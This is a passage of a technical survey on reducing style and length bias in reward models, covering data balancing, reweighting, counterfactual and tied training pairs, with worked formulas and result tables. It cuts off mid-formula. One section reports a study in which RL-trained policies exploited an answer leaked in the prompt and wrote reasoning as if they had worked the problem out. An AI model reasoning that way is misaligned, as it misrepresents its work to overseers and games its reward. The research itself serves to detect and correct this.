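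Agrawal and colleagues say that the models reward fluency and plausibility more than correctness, but their comparison does not vary fluency. Testing for fluency would require scoring the same invalid step in polished and in clumsy wording. Some of the difference between models is in how strict they are. GenPRM-7B, which accepted 52% of correct steps and 26% of incorrect ones, was far stricter than Qwen-PRM-7B, but both accepted correct steps 26 points more often than incorrect ones.

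*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested reward models that judge images and text. Some were accurate on average but changed their verdict when an instruction was reworded, while others were stable under rewording but consistently wrong.

### Reasoning written to fit a leaked answer

A solution can also misrepresent how the model found the answer. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), language models learned through reinforcement learning to exploit an answer hidden in the prompt. In the maths version, the correct answer appeared as the question's index number, and the model wrote steps as if it had worked the problem out. Zhang and colleagues called a correct solution a shortcut if the same model got the question wrong without the hidden answer.

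Zhang and colleagues built a balanced set of solutions that were faithful and correct, faithful and wrong, shortcut and correct, or shortcut and wrong. The wrong shortcuts followed a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. Two Skywork-Reward-V2 models scored the solutions, and the researchers accepted those above a threshold. The share of accepted solutions that were correct exceeded the share that were faithful by 9.4 percentage points in maths and 7.15 in code. They conclude that reward models favour shortcut reasoning because a justification written for a known answer often reads more fluently than an honest attempt.

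The gap is weak evidence for that conclusion. A perfect judge of correctness would accept all the correct solutions, both faithful and shortcut, and none of the wrong ones. Its accepted solutions would be 100% correct and 50% faithful, a gap of 50 points, even though the judge had no preference for shortcuts. The gap shows only that the reward models accepted more correct shortcuts than faithful but wrong solutions. Evidence of a preference for fluent justification would be correct shortcuts scoring higher than correct faithful solutions to the same questions. Zhang and colleagues did not test fluency separately.

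The result does show a limit of scoring text, because valid written steps don't reveal whether the policy started from a leaked answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore interrupted the policy's reasoning after each step and measured how strongly it had settled on an answer. Policies that used the hint tended to settle early, but a policy may also do so because a question is easy, so the signal isn't proof of a shortcut. Appending a warning to the flagged solutions made the reward models accept a larger share of faithful ones.

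### From maths to open-ended advice

Results on maths may not carry over to requests for advice, where there is no answer key to separate style from substance. Extra words and hedges add little to a correct maths answer, but in advice they are more often informative, for example when they mention an exception that applies to the user's tenancy dispute. Agreeing with users about their own priorities can also be part of a good answer.

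Results vary by subject even among questions with known answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 preferred the hedged wrong answer in 6% of cases on maths and 63% on PlausibleQA. If a preference can reverse between two sets of factual questions, measuring it on maths is a poor guide to its size, or even its direction, on requests for advice. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that most of their study is limited to verifiable tasks and that the trade-off between length and correctness is harder to measure on other tasks.

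Some checks are still possible without an answer key. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models prefer answers that suit a particular user. A classifier that its developers trained on style alone could not reliably identify the better answers. They also had a language model paraphrase every answer, and the reward models' preferences mostly stayed the same. The reward models are therefore unlikely to be relying on wording, but the paraphrases kept the factual content, so the check can't show whether that content was good advice.

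## Balancing, filtering and reweighting the training data

Developers can try to reduce style reliance by changing the preference data without changing the training method. The simplest remedy is to make a style feature equally common among chosen and rejected answers. If the longer answer wins in half of the pairs, length alone no longer helps predict which answer annotators choose.

### Dropping pairs or reweighting them

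Take 1,000 preference pairs in which annotators chose the longer answer 650 times and the shorter one 350 times. A reward model that could see only length would give it a weight of ln(650/350) = 0.62. A developer can drop 300 of the 650 pairs at random, which leaves 350 of each kind. The alternative is to keep all the pairs and change how much each one counts in the loss:

L(r) = −Σ wᵢ · log σ(r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)) / Σ wᵢ.

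Setting w to 500/650 = 0.77 where the longer answer won and to 500/350 = 1.43 where it lost makes each group count as 500 pairs. Either method reduces the weight on length to ln 1 = 0.

Reweighting wastes less data than dropping pairs. Statisticians measure the precision lost to unequal weights with the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². It is 910 here, compared with 700 after dropping. However, large weights magnify labelling errors. If the split were 950 to 50, each of the 50 pairs would need a weight of 10, so an error in one of them would count ten times.

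Both methods can be harmful when longer answers win because they are more complete. In the following version of the 1,000 pairs, annotators prefer more complete answers and are indifferent to padding.

| What the extra length contains | Longer chosen | Shorter chosen | Log-odds for longer answer | Log-odds after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 400 | 100 | 1.39 | 0.77 |
| Padding | 250 | 250 | 0 | −0.62 |

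Balancing multiplies the odds in both rows by 350/650, which subtracts 0.62 from the log-odds. A reward model that can detect completeness will learn a length penalty that no annotator wanted, and a complete answer's lead over a shorter, incomplete one will drop by almost half. A model that can't detect completeness will lose length as its only clue to it, and its accuracy on the original pairs will fall from 65% to 50%. If annotators had simply liked long answers, the same procedure would have worked perfectly. Both cases produce the same totals of 650 and 350, so a developer can't tell from the totals whether balancing will help.

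### Balancing several features

Removing the imbalance in length can leave the imbalance in formatting almost unchanged. Suppose that in each of the 1,000 pairs one answer is longer and one has a list, and that in 700 pairs the longer answer is the one with the list.

| Kind of pair | Longer chosen | Shorter chosen | After dropping 300 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer has the list | 500 | 200 | 269 and 200 |
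| Shorter answer has the list | 150 | 150 | 81 and 150 |

The answer with the list wins in 65% of the original pairs and still wins in 60% of the balanced ones. An additive reward model fitted to the original data would give length and lists a weight of 0.46 each. After balancing, the weight on lists is still 0.46, but the weight on length falls to −0.16. The model now slightly penalizes length because balancing also treated wins that were due to the lists as if they were due to length.

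Balancing within each row would fix this by leaving 200 pairs of each kind in the first row and 150 in the second. With more features, there may be too few pairs to balance. Each feature can be more common in the chosen answer, more common in the rejected answer or equally common in both, so ten features produce 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible patterns. Balancing requires each pattern to have its mirror image in the data. Skywork-Reward-Preference v0.2, a widely used dataset, has 77,012 pairs, or about 1.3 per pattern. Because real pairs are spread unevenly, many patterns have no examples, and reweighting can't make up for them. Balancing also doesn't correct for features that the developer hasn't measured.

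### Early trials with length

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues tried three changes to the data. They balanced length by grouping pairs by length difference in steps of 10 tokens, then dropping pairs until the longer answer won as often as it lost in each group. They filtered the data by keeping the roughly half of pairs on which an earlier reward model had little confidence, in case a few easy pairs were teaching the preference for length. They also added random pairs, in which the rejected answer to a prompt is labeled better than an answer to a different prompt. Each cell below gives the reward model's accuracy, followed by the correlation between length and reward among eight answers to the same prompt.

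| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Filtered | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |
| Random pairs added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

Balancing removed the correlation between length and reward on WebGPT and Stack, but accuracy fell by 8 to 9 points. The balanced WebGPT model did worse than a rule that always picks the longer answer, which is right 55.7% of the time. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed. Singhal and colleagues suggest that even balanced training can leave a model dominated by easy features such as length. Another possible reason is that helpful answers in RLCD tend to be longer.

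They also trained policies on these reward models. The next table gives the policies' average answer length in tokens and how often language-model judges preferred their answers to those of a policy trained on the original reward model. There is no result for the balanced WebGPT model.

| Reward model's data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Balanced | – | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
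| Filtered | 141, 44% | 244, 44% | 97, 50% |
| Random pairs added | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |

With balancing, the policy's answers on Stack became shorter than before training (203 tokens) and the judges preferred them, but on RLCD the judges preferred the original policy. Adding random pairs preserved accuracy and weakened the length correlation on all three datasets, but the RLCD policy then wrote longer answers than the original one. A weaker correlation on a fixed sample of answers therefore didn't guarantee shorter answers after optimisation.

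### Curation in Skywork-Reward-V2

Developers of recent reward models have worked more on correcting labels than on equalising style. For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and chose the training data from those pairs in two stages.

The first stage ran for eight rounds and produced about a million pairs. Human annotators followed written guidelines and could consult search engines and language models, but had to make the final judgement themselves. They had to use a search engine to check factual claims. A reward model trained on labels from language models was then tested on the human labels. For each pair the model got wrong, the program retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. It retrieved fewer for pairs the model got right, for example four if the model had given the human choice a probability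 of 60% and one if it had given 90%. Several language models labelled the retrieved pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples, and the next round began.

The second stage used no human annotators. Pairs stayed in the data without relabelling if the best reward model from the first stage was confident enough in their existing labels. A second reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, provided another check. This kind of selection is risky because a reward model that favours long answers will tend to confirm labels that favour them. The human labels reduce this risk only to the extent that style didn't influence the annotators.

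Liu and colleagues report that the resulting models resist stylistic bias, and the best of them reached the high RM-Bench scores described earlier. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B also judged correctness more accurately than INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, a much larger earlier model. It scored 75.1%, compared with 64.4%, on PPE Correctness, a benchmark of answers that are unambiguously right or wrong.

Curated data did not make every model resistant. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 90.3% on easy RM-Bench pairs and 54.8% on hard ones. By the estimate used for RM-Bench above, its style bonus is 0.59 standard deviations, close to INF-ORM's 0.66. Good labels may not be enough for a model too small to judge correctness well. Fein and colleagues also found that models from this series scored padded maths solutions too low, so their resistance to long answers may partly come from penalising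 length.

Liu and colleagues claim strong downstream performance, a term they use for both best-of-N selection and policy training. *Human-AI Curation Synergy*, the conference version of the paper, repeats the claim. A policy trained with these reward models could perform well overall and still have learned to exploit some feature of style.

### DynaCF: weights that follow the model

A reward model's reliance on style changes as it learns, but fixed weights don't adjust to that change. DynaCF, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2026, recalculates each pair's weight during training.

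Before training, a program edits the chosen answer in each pair using fixed rules. For chat, it removes headings, bullets and bold type, replaces flattering or overconfident phrases with neutral ones, and deletes repetition and filler. It shortens the chosen answer only if that answer is much longer than the rejected one. The rules for maths leave equations and reasoning steps alone, and those for code change only the comments and the text around the code. An edited answer must share at least 55% of its words with the original, or 75% for code and 85% for maths, and in maths and code it must also keep every number.

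During training, the current reward model scores the original and edited versions. Let m be the chosen answer's lead over the rejected answer, and mₖ the lead of its k-th edited version. With K edited versions, the pair's sensitivity is

s = (1/K) · Σ |m − mₖ| + μ · (share of edited versions with mₖ < 0),

where μ is an extra penalty for edits that reverse the preference. The pair then receives the weight

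w = max(0.1, 1 − s).

For instance, suppose the chosen answer leads by 0.5. Removing its headings reduces the lead to 0.4, and removing its filler instead leaves it 0.2 behind. The average change is 0.4 and half of the edits reverse the preference, so with μ = 0.2 the sensitivity is 0.5 and the pair counts half as much as usual. A pair with no usable edits keeps its full weight. The edited versions are used only to measure sensitivity, not to train the model.

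This is, in effect, a soft form of balancing. Pairs in which an elaborate answer won tend to lose weight, while those in which a plain answer won keep their weight because there is little style to remove. Liu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the method never edits the rejected answers, and they warn that some edits may remove useful information. In chat, an edited answer can pass the check after losing much of its wording, so a pair may lose weight because the reward model correctly penalized missing content.

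Liu and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3 on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, with and without DynaCF.

| Model and training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench average | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary | 91.3% | 74.4% | 41.3% | 69.0% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 91.1% | 78.2% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 66.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary | 90.3% | 76.6% | 49.8% | 72.2% | 67.9% |
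| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 90.4% | 78.0% | 54.4% | 74.2% | 68.0% |

Accuracy on correctness held up in both models, and normal accuracy rose. By the same estimate as before, the style bonus fell only from 0.79 to 0.67 standard deviations in the smaller model and from 0.65 to 0.60 in the larger one. About half of the gain on hard pairs came from the smaller bonus, and the rest came from a larger lead for correct answers, which also explains why easy accuracy didn't fall. Liu and colleagues don't report how much results vary across training runs, so small differences, such as the 0.1-point difference on RewardBench 2, may be noise.

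It mattered a great deal when the weights were computed. When Liu and colleagues computed them once, before training, the 4B model's hard accuracy was 38.5%, worse than with ordinary training. Computing them once after a short initial phase gave 40.2%, and more frequent updates raised accuracy steadily to 50.0%. Before a model has learned to score answers, its scores can't show which pairs will later teach it to rely on style. The repeated scoring adds about 12% overhead to training. Liu and colleagues tested DynaCF only on benchmarks and did not use it to train a policy.

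### Reweighting by susceptibilities

DynaCF depends on rules for editing style. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues instead estimated how each training pair affects the reward model's errors on RM-Bench, then weighted the pairs to shift those errors in a desired direction. They used 74,508 pairs from Skywork-Reward-Preference v0.2 and a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B.

The estimate relies on small random changes to the trained model. Wang and colleagues generated 400 slightly altered copies that still fitted the training data well. For each copy, they recorded the loss on individual training pairs and the loss φ on a set of RM-Bench comparisons, such as the hard ones. The susceptibility of φ to training pair j is

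χⱼ = −Cov(φ, ℓⱼ − L),

where ℓⱼ is the loss on pair j, L is the average loss over the training data, and the covariance is taken across the copies. If the copies that fit pair j unusually well also tend to do well on hard comparisons, the covariance is positive and χⱼ is negative. Giving that pair more weight should then reduce the hard loss. The method thus predicts the effect of a change in the data without retraining the model for each pair.

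Wang and colleagues next specified the change they wanted. Their first target was (2, −1, −2) for the easy, normal and hard losses, which means making the model worse on easy pairs, where style helps, and better on the others. The weights are

ρⱼ = 1 + α · (χ⁺ · target)ⱼ.

Here χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the table of susceptibilities, and α sets the strength. The pseudo-inverse gives the smallest change in weights expected to produce the target. For the 5.3% of pairs whose weight came out negative, they swapped the chosen and rejected answers and used the absolute value of the weight. They then trained a new reward model on the reweighted data. A second, more detailed target set separate goals for chat, code, maths, requests that should be refused and harmless requests that sound alarming. The results are averages over five training runs.

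| Weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench average | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| First target | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Detailed target | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

With the first target, performance on correctness fell only slightly, by 1.5 points in normal accuracy and 1.4 on RewardBench 2. But the effect varied widely by domain. In code, hard accuracy barely changed (29.1% to 29.4%). In chat, it rose from 29.9% to 65.9%, while easy accuracy fell to 65.5%. Because hard and easy accuracy were nearly equal, the average style bonus in chat was close to zero. But normal accuracy in chat was well above both, at 74.3%, so style probably still affected the scores, raising them for some answers and lowering them for others.

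The correction went too far on harmless requests that sound alarming. Easy accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2% because the model now often preferred a short refusal to a full answer. Wang and colleagues traced this to 2,112 training pairs in which a helpful answer was preferred to a refusal less than half its length. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, and 27% had swapped labels, so the model was sometimes trained to prefer the refusal. Resetting their weights to 1 cut the loss in easy accuracy from 44 points to 13 without reducing the overall gain on hard pairs. The extra length in these pairs was the substance of the answer, as in the worked example where longer answers supplied missing information.

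Weights based on length alone did much worse. In a single run, they raised hard accuracy to 72.0% but lowered easy accuracy to 46.3% and the RewardBench 2 score by 9.4 points. Wang and colleagues matched the strength of these weights to that of their own method and did not tune them, so a weaker length correction might have done better.

The detailed target avoided the preference for refusals, but it swapped the labels of 18.1% of pairs and lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points. That drop matters because RewardBench 2 is a more independent test than RM-Bench, whose comparisons Wang and colleagues used both to determine the weights and to measure the improvement. They did, however, consult RewardBench 2 when choosing the target and strength.

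The weights carried over well to other sizes of Gemma 2. With the first target, hard accuracy rose by 16.0 points in the 2B model and 13.6 in the 27B model, but by only 2.8 in Llama 3.1 8B. Reusing the weights saves a lot of computation, since estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on high-end GPUs. Wang and colleagues did not train a policy on any of these reward models. They suggest that a future version could set its targets from the policy's behaviour instead of the reward model's losses.

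## Adding counterfactual and tied pairs to the training data

Reweighting can only use comparisons that are already in the data. If annotators never compared a plain correct answer with a polished wrong one, a developer has to write that pair. If the styled answer loses in every new pair, the reward model can learn to dislike the style. Adding pairs labelled as ties teaches it to ignore the style instead.

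### Losing pairs and tied pairs

Suppose two answers have the same substance but only one has a list, and let w be the number of points the reward model adds for the list. In a losing pair, the answer with the list is always the rejected one. The Bradley–Terry loss and its gradient are

L = −log σ(−w), dL/dw = σ(w).

Training moves w in the opposite direction to the gradient. Because σ(w) is positive for every w, the weight keeps falling after it has passed zero. In a tied pair, each answer counts as the winner half of the time:

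L = −½ · [log σ(w) + log σ(−w)], dL/dw = σ(w) − ½ = ½ · tanh(w/2).

This gradient is zero at w = 0 and negative below it, so training also corrects a weight that has become negative.

| Current weight on lists | Gradient, losing pair | Gradient, tied pair |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.27 | −0.23 |

Labelling ties at random has the same average effect, because a label that contradicts the model's prediction changes the weight more than one that matches it. At w = 2, a label favouring the list raises the weight with a gradient of size 0.12, while a label against it lowers the weight with a gradient of size 0.88.

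In practice, developers mix the new pairs with ordinary data. Suppose annotators compared 1,000 pairs of responses, where the two responses in each pair differ only in whether they have a list, and chose the one with the list in 650 pairs. The table shows the weight that best fits the combined data.

| New pairs added | All losing | All tied |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 300 | 0 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | −0.73 | 0.30 |
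| 10,000 | −2.77 | 0.05 |

Losing pairs work much faster than ties, but the right number depends on how strong the initial preference was. Ties can't overshoot, but it takes thousands of them to remove most of the preference. If people do want lists, both kinds of pair move the model away from what they want.

### Rewriting rejected answers

To correct the four reward models they had tested, Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned them on pairs in which only the rejected answer had a given feature. They took pairs from the Skywork training data in which neither answer had the feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. They left the chosen answer unchanged and still labeled it as preferred. They made 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each feature, and for structure and for jargon they added 250 ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena.

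These pairs differ in quality as well as style, because the rewritten answer was already the worse one. If the chosen answer leads by D points before the rewrite, the gradient for the style weight w becomes σ(w − D), which shrinks as D grows but never reaches zero. With w = 0.62, the gradient is 0.38 when D = 1.10, compared with 0.65 when D = 0.

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and the human rate fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Results differed widely by feature. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals for miscalibration.

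| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

(The main text gives the two largest reductions as 22.8 and 17.1 points.) Miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute both increases to overcorrection. The reward models had chosen structured answers about as often as people did, and flattering answers slightly less often, but the new pairs still penalised both features.

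The intervals for length, sycophancy and structure include zero, so the data clearly support an improvement only for vagueness and jargon, and they don't establish the two increases. The intervals may be wider than necessary, because the calculation treats the results before and after training as separate samples even though they come from the same pairs.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also combined 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness. Skew fell from 60.1% to 45.2% for length, from 47.5% to just over 23% for jargon and from about 61% to 38.5% for vagueness. Miscalibration fell by 3.6, 15.1 and 17.9 points, respectively. Correcting the three features together worked nearly as well as correcting them one at a time. Average accuracy on RewardBench fell by about 0.9%.

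The test was not fully held out, because GPT-4o used the same instructions to add the features to the training and test answers. The reward models may have learned to recognise GPT-4o's way of adding jargon rather than jargon in general. They may also have learned to penalise GPT-4o's wording, since the rewritten answer lost in every new pair. The test couldn't reveal such a penalty, because GPT-4o had written both versions of each test answer. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a policy using the corrected models, and they describe RewardBench as a coarse measure of a reward model's usefulness.

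### Answers borrowed from other prompts

*RRM* (2024), short for robust reward model training, creates new training pairs from existing answers without rewriting them. It matches a prompt's own answers with random answers to other prompts, and labels the prompt's own answer as better. It also pairs two answers to other prompts and labels them as tied. If the prompt asks about baking bread, an answer about tax law may be just as long and well organised as one about bread, but it doesn't help the user.

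Winners and losers can balance in style without anyone measuring it. Suppose chosen answers are on average 40 words longer than rejected ones. A randomly borrowed answer has an average length halfway between the two, so chosen answers are 20 words longer than borrowed ones and rejected answers are 20 words shorter. If chosen and rejected answers appear as winners equally often, the average difference is zero. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues used only rejected answers as winners in their random pairs, which makes the winners slightly shorter on average than the losers.

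*RRM* reports that the method improved both the reward model's accuracy and the quality of policies trained with it. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also found the method effective. The method's weakness is that irrelevant answers are easy to detect. When a user asks for a bread recipe, a reward model can reject an answer about tax law without being able to tell whether a recipe has the right amount of yeast.

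### Editing the substance

CROME, which Srivastava, Singh and colleagues introduced in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, adds pairs of answers that differ in correctness or another aspect of quality. Gemini 2.0 Flash first lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of these qualities, and the better version becomes the preferred answer in the pair.

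Such an edit often changes the style too. For example, a clearer answer may also be longer. CROME therefore places the same two answers under an unrelated question and labels them a tie. This teaches the reward model to prefer the clearer answer when it answers the question, but not to reward its extra length when neither answer is relevant. CROME also makes ties from the original preference pairs this way. Ties use the loss formula given above, weighted equally with the loss for ordinary pairs. To focus training on informative examples, the researchers kept only the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model was wrong or uncertain.

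Srivastava and colleagues trained ordinary, RRM and CROME reward models on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench for models trained with the Bradley–Terry loss.

| Base model | Ordinary | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 65.5% | 67.0% | 72.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.7% | 78.2% | 80.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |

CROME's lead over RRM came mainly from safety questions, where it was 6 to 11 points more accurate. On the difficult chat questions, it was 4.3 points better than RRM with the smallest model but 1.0 and 3.3 points worse with the other two. The edits to substance may therefore have taught the models more about harmful content than about style.

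The researchers also compared ways of making ties. Training with any kind of tie worked better than training with edits to substance alone. Placing answers under unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench. Rewriting the rejected answer to match the chosen answer's content, while keeping its own style, gave the best results on reWordBench, the benchmark of altered inputs. Paraphrased answers were less suitable in principle, because a paraphrase can accidentally change the content and its style changes may not resemble the differences between real answers.

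Srivastava and colleagues tested the reward models with best-of-N selection but did not train a policy with reinforcement learning. Gemma-2-9B-IT generated N answers to each of RewardBench's 2,985 prompts, each reward model picked one answer, and GPT-4 compared the chosen answers.

| N | CROME wins | Ordinary model wins | Ties | CROME's share excluding ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.1% | 13.9% | 58.1% | 67% |
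| 8 | 34.3% | 17.2% | 48.4% | 67% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 20.5% | 39.5% | 66% |
| 32 | 44.8% | 21.9% | 33.3% | 67% |

CROME's win rate rises with N only because there are fewer ties, and its share of the decided comparisons stays at about two-thirds. This is good evidence that CROME picks answers GPT-4 prefers, but it doesn't show that CROME's advantage grows with N. The results were almost the same against RRM as against the ordinary model, so RRM's higher benchmark accuracy seems to have brought little benefit here. GPT-4's verdicts may themselves depend on style, but CROME also selected better solutions than both other models on GSM8K, where answers are right or wrong.

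### Separate pairs for length and content

In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) used two kinds of new pairs to correct a preference for long answers. They started with 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer. GPT-4o-mini wrote about 474,000 versions of these answers that changed the length but kept the content, for example by adding or removing filler. It wrote another 471,000 that changed the content but kept the length, for example by replacing a specific detail with a vague one.

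A reward model then scored the original answers and the versions of different length. If the model had preferred a long answer A to a shorter answer B, but preferred B once A was cut to B's length, the researchers took this as a sign that it had originally chosen A for its length. They counted a pair as biased when more than half of its new versions reversed the preference, which happened for 47% of pairs. For the biased pairs, they added training examples in which B beats the shortened A, and others in which an answer beats a version of the same length with worse content. The final training set had 412,286 examples.

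The method assumes that a rewriter can change length without changing content. If shortening A removed a useful fact, the preference should reverse, and the new label would teach the model that the full answer's content was worse than B's. A classifier checked whether the content had stayed the same, but this check and the length check together removed only about 1% of the new versions. The rewrites could have been good, or the checks could have been lenient.

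Kim and colleagues compared their models with an existing reward model, HRO, and with ODIN, a design that scores length and quality separately. All of these models are based on OpenLLaMA-3B. The last column gives accuracy on Chatbot Arena pairs in which people preferred a much shorter answer.

| Reward model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Shorter answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRO | 48.6% | 25.0% | 24.9% |
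| ODIN | 49.6% | 21.9% | 46.3% |
| New pairs, trained from the base model | 48.6% | 27.8% | 50.8% |
| New pairs, trained from HRO | 50.6% | 27.6% | 49.3% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the method reduces length bias without harming general performance, but the models performed little better than guessing to begin with. Guessing gives 50% on RewardBench and about 25% on RewardBench 2, where the model usually has to find one good answer among four. The increase from 24.9% to about 50% in the last column shows that the models stopped systematically choosing the longer answer, but a model that chose at random would also score about 50%.

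The results for policies are more encouraging. The researchers used PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to train a policy with each reward model, then compared each policy's answers with those of Llama-2-7B-chat on AlpacaEval.

| Policy trained on | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward model (starting policy) | 25.7% | 17.0% | 2,061 |
| HRO | 28.5% | 19.0% | 2,048 |
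| ODIN | 11.3% | 12.2% | 1,026 |
| New pairs, trained from the base model | 30.7% | 36.1% | 1,072 |
| New pairs, trained from HRO | 32.6% | 37.2% | 1,118 |

The corrected reward models produced policies whose answers were about half as long and won slightly more often, even without length control. Short answers alone can't explain the higher win rate, because ODIN's policy wrote answers of similar length and won far less often. The new reward models had therefore learned something useful that the benchmarks didn't measure. The pairs with degraded content may have taught them to detect vagueness, which may matter more for a small policy's everyday answers than for RewardBench's questions.

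### How preference training learns style

In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) explain mathematically why ties help. They study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO uses the same logistic loss, and an answer's score is β times the log of the ratio of the policy's probability for that answer to the starting policy's. The analysis also applies to reward models when scores are weighted sums of features.

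They assume that annotators respond only to quality and that differences in score remain small, so that the logistic function is nearly a straight line. With one quality feature and one style feature, the trained weight on style, measured from its starting value, is

w_style = (2/β) · (Q · a_s − C · a_q) / (Q · S − C²).

a_q and a_s are the average amounts by which chosen answers exceed rejected ones in quality and style. Q and S are the averages of the squared differences, and C is the average product of the two differences. Style can gain weight because chosen answers have more of it on average (a_s) or because it varies with quality (C), which Moya and colleagues call correlation leakage.

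The two answers in a tie have equal quality, and random labels make the average style difference zero. Adding ties therefore leaves the top of the fraction unchanged, apart from a common factor that cancels. But it increases S, because the tied answers differ in style. If a share α of the training pairs are ordinary and the ties have an average squared style difference of T, S becomes S + T · (1 − α)/α, which shrinks the style weight towards zero.

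The table gives an invented example with β = Q = S = 1, C = 0.5 and a_q = 0.2. In the last two columns, a quarter of the pairs are ties with T = 3.

| Chosen answers' average lead in style | Weight on quality | Weight on style | Quality, with ties | Style, with ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.53 | −0.27 | 0.46 | −0.11 |

In the last row, the model penalises style even though style is balanced between chosen and rejected answers. Balancing had the same side effect in the earlier example with lists and length. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) makes the related point that cancelling the average difference in style doesn't remove leakage. Tied pairs reduce the unwanted weight whether it is positive or negative.

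Moya and colleagues prove that the style weight is "generically" nonzero whenever a_s or C is nonzero. The middle row is an exception, in which the two effects cancel when annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model and judge by quality alone, and the reward model can measure quality perfectly. Style then doesn't help predict their choices once quality is known. Real reward models are unlikely to measure quality perfectly, but the exception shows that a correlation between style and quality isn't enough to make a model rely on style.

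The proof that ties help also requires a technical stability condition and tied responses that are equal in quality but different in style. Approximately equal quality is enough for a similar effect. Each tie must be labelled at random or in both directions, because labelling every tie in the same direction would turn the ties into losing pairs.

### Testing tie training

Simulations with artificial features support the theory. In linear models, ties reduced the style weights to about a third of their original size, as the formula predicts. Moya and colleagues also trained a small neural network on data in which style correlated with quality, then tested it on data in which the correlation was reversed. Its accuracy stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. When a quarter of the pairs were ties, accuracy rose to about 70%, although the benefit appeared only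 with larger training sets.

The test on a language model was also artificial. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct chose between two hotels described by lists of facts. Price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better. In the training data, irrelevant facts such as the building's age and the lobby's size correlated almost perfectly with quality. The researchers then removed or reversed that correlation. They compared ordinary DPO with training that added 30% ties. The tied hotels had very different irrelevant facts in one version and less different ones in another.

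| Training | Relationship kept | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties, small contrast | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties, large contrast | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Adding ties gave both models the same amount of extra training data, so the extra data can't explain why ties with a large contrast worked better. This model did better when the relationship between the irrelevant facts and quality was reversed than when it was removed. If the facts almost perfectly oppose quality, they reduce the better hotel's lead but don't overturn it as long as their total weight is smaller than quality's. When the facts vary independently of quality, they can outweigh a small difference in quality.

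The hotel test shows that tie training can work in a language model, but the test's irrelevant facts are not style in the sense used for reward models. According to a companion LessWrong post, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, the method still needs testing on larger models, real data and actual problems such as wordiness and flattery.

### Choosing which ties to add

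Some ties have almost no effect, because the gradient above is zero when the model already gives both answers the same score. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, October 2026) proposed two ways to find the useful ties, using a model already trained on the ordinary pairs.

The more precise method estimates each tie's influence on style reliance, which they define as the average squared contribution of style to the difference in score. For tie j, this influence is

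A_j = (β/2N) · tanh(m_j/2) · g_j,

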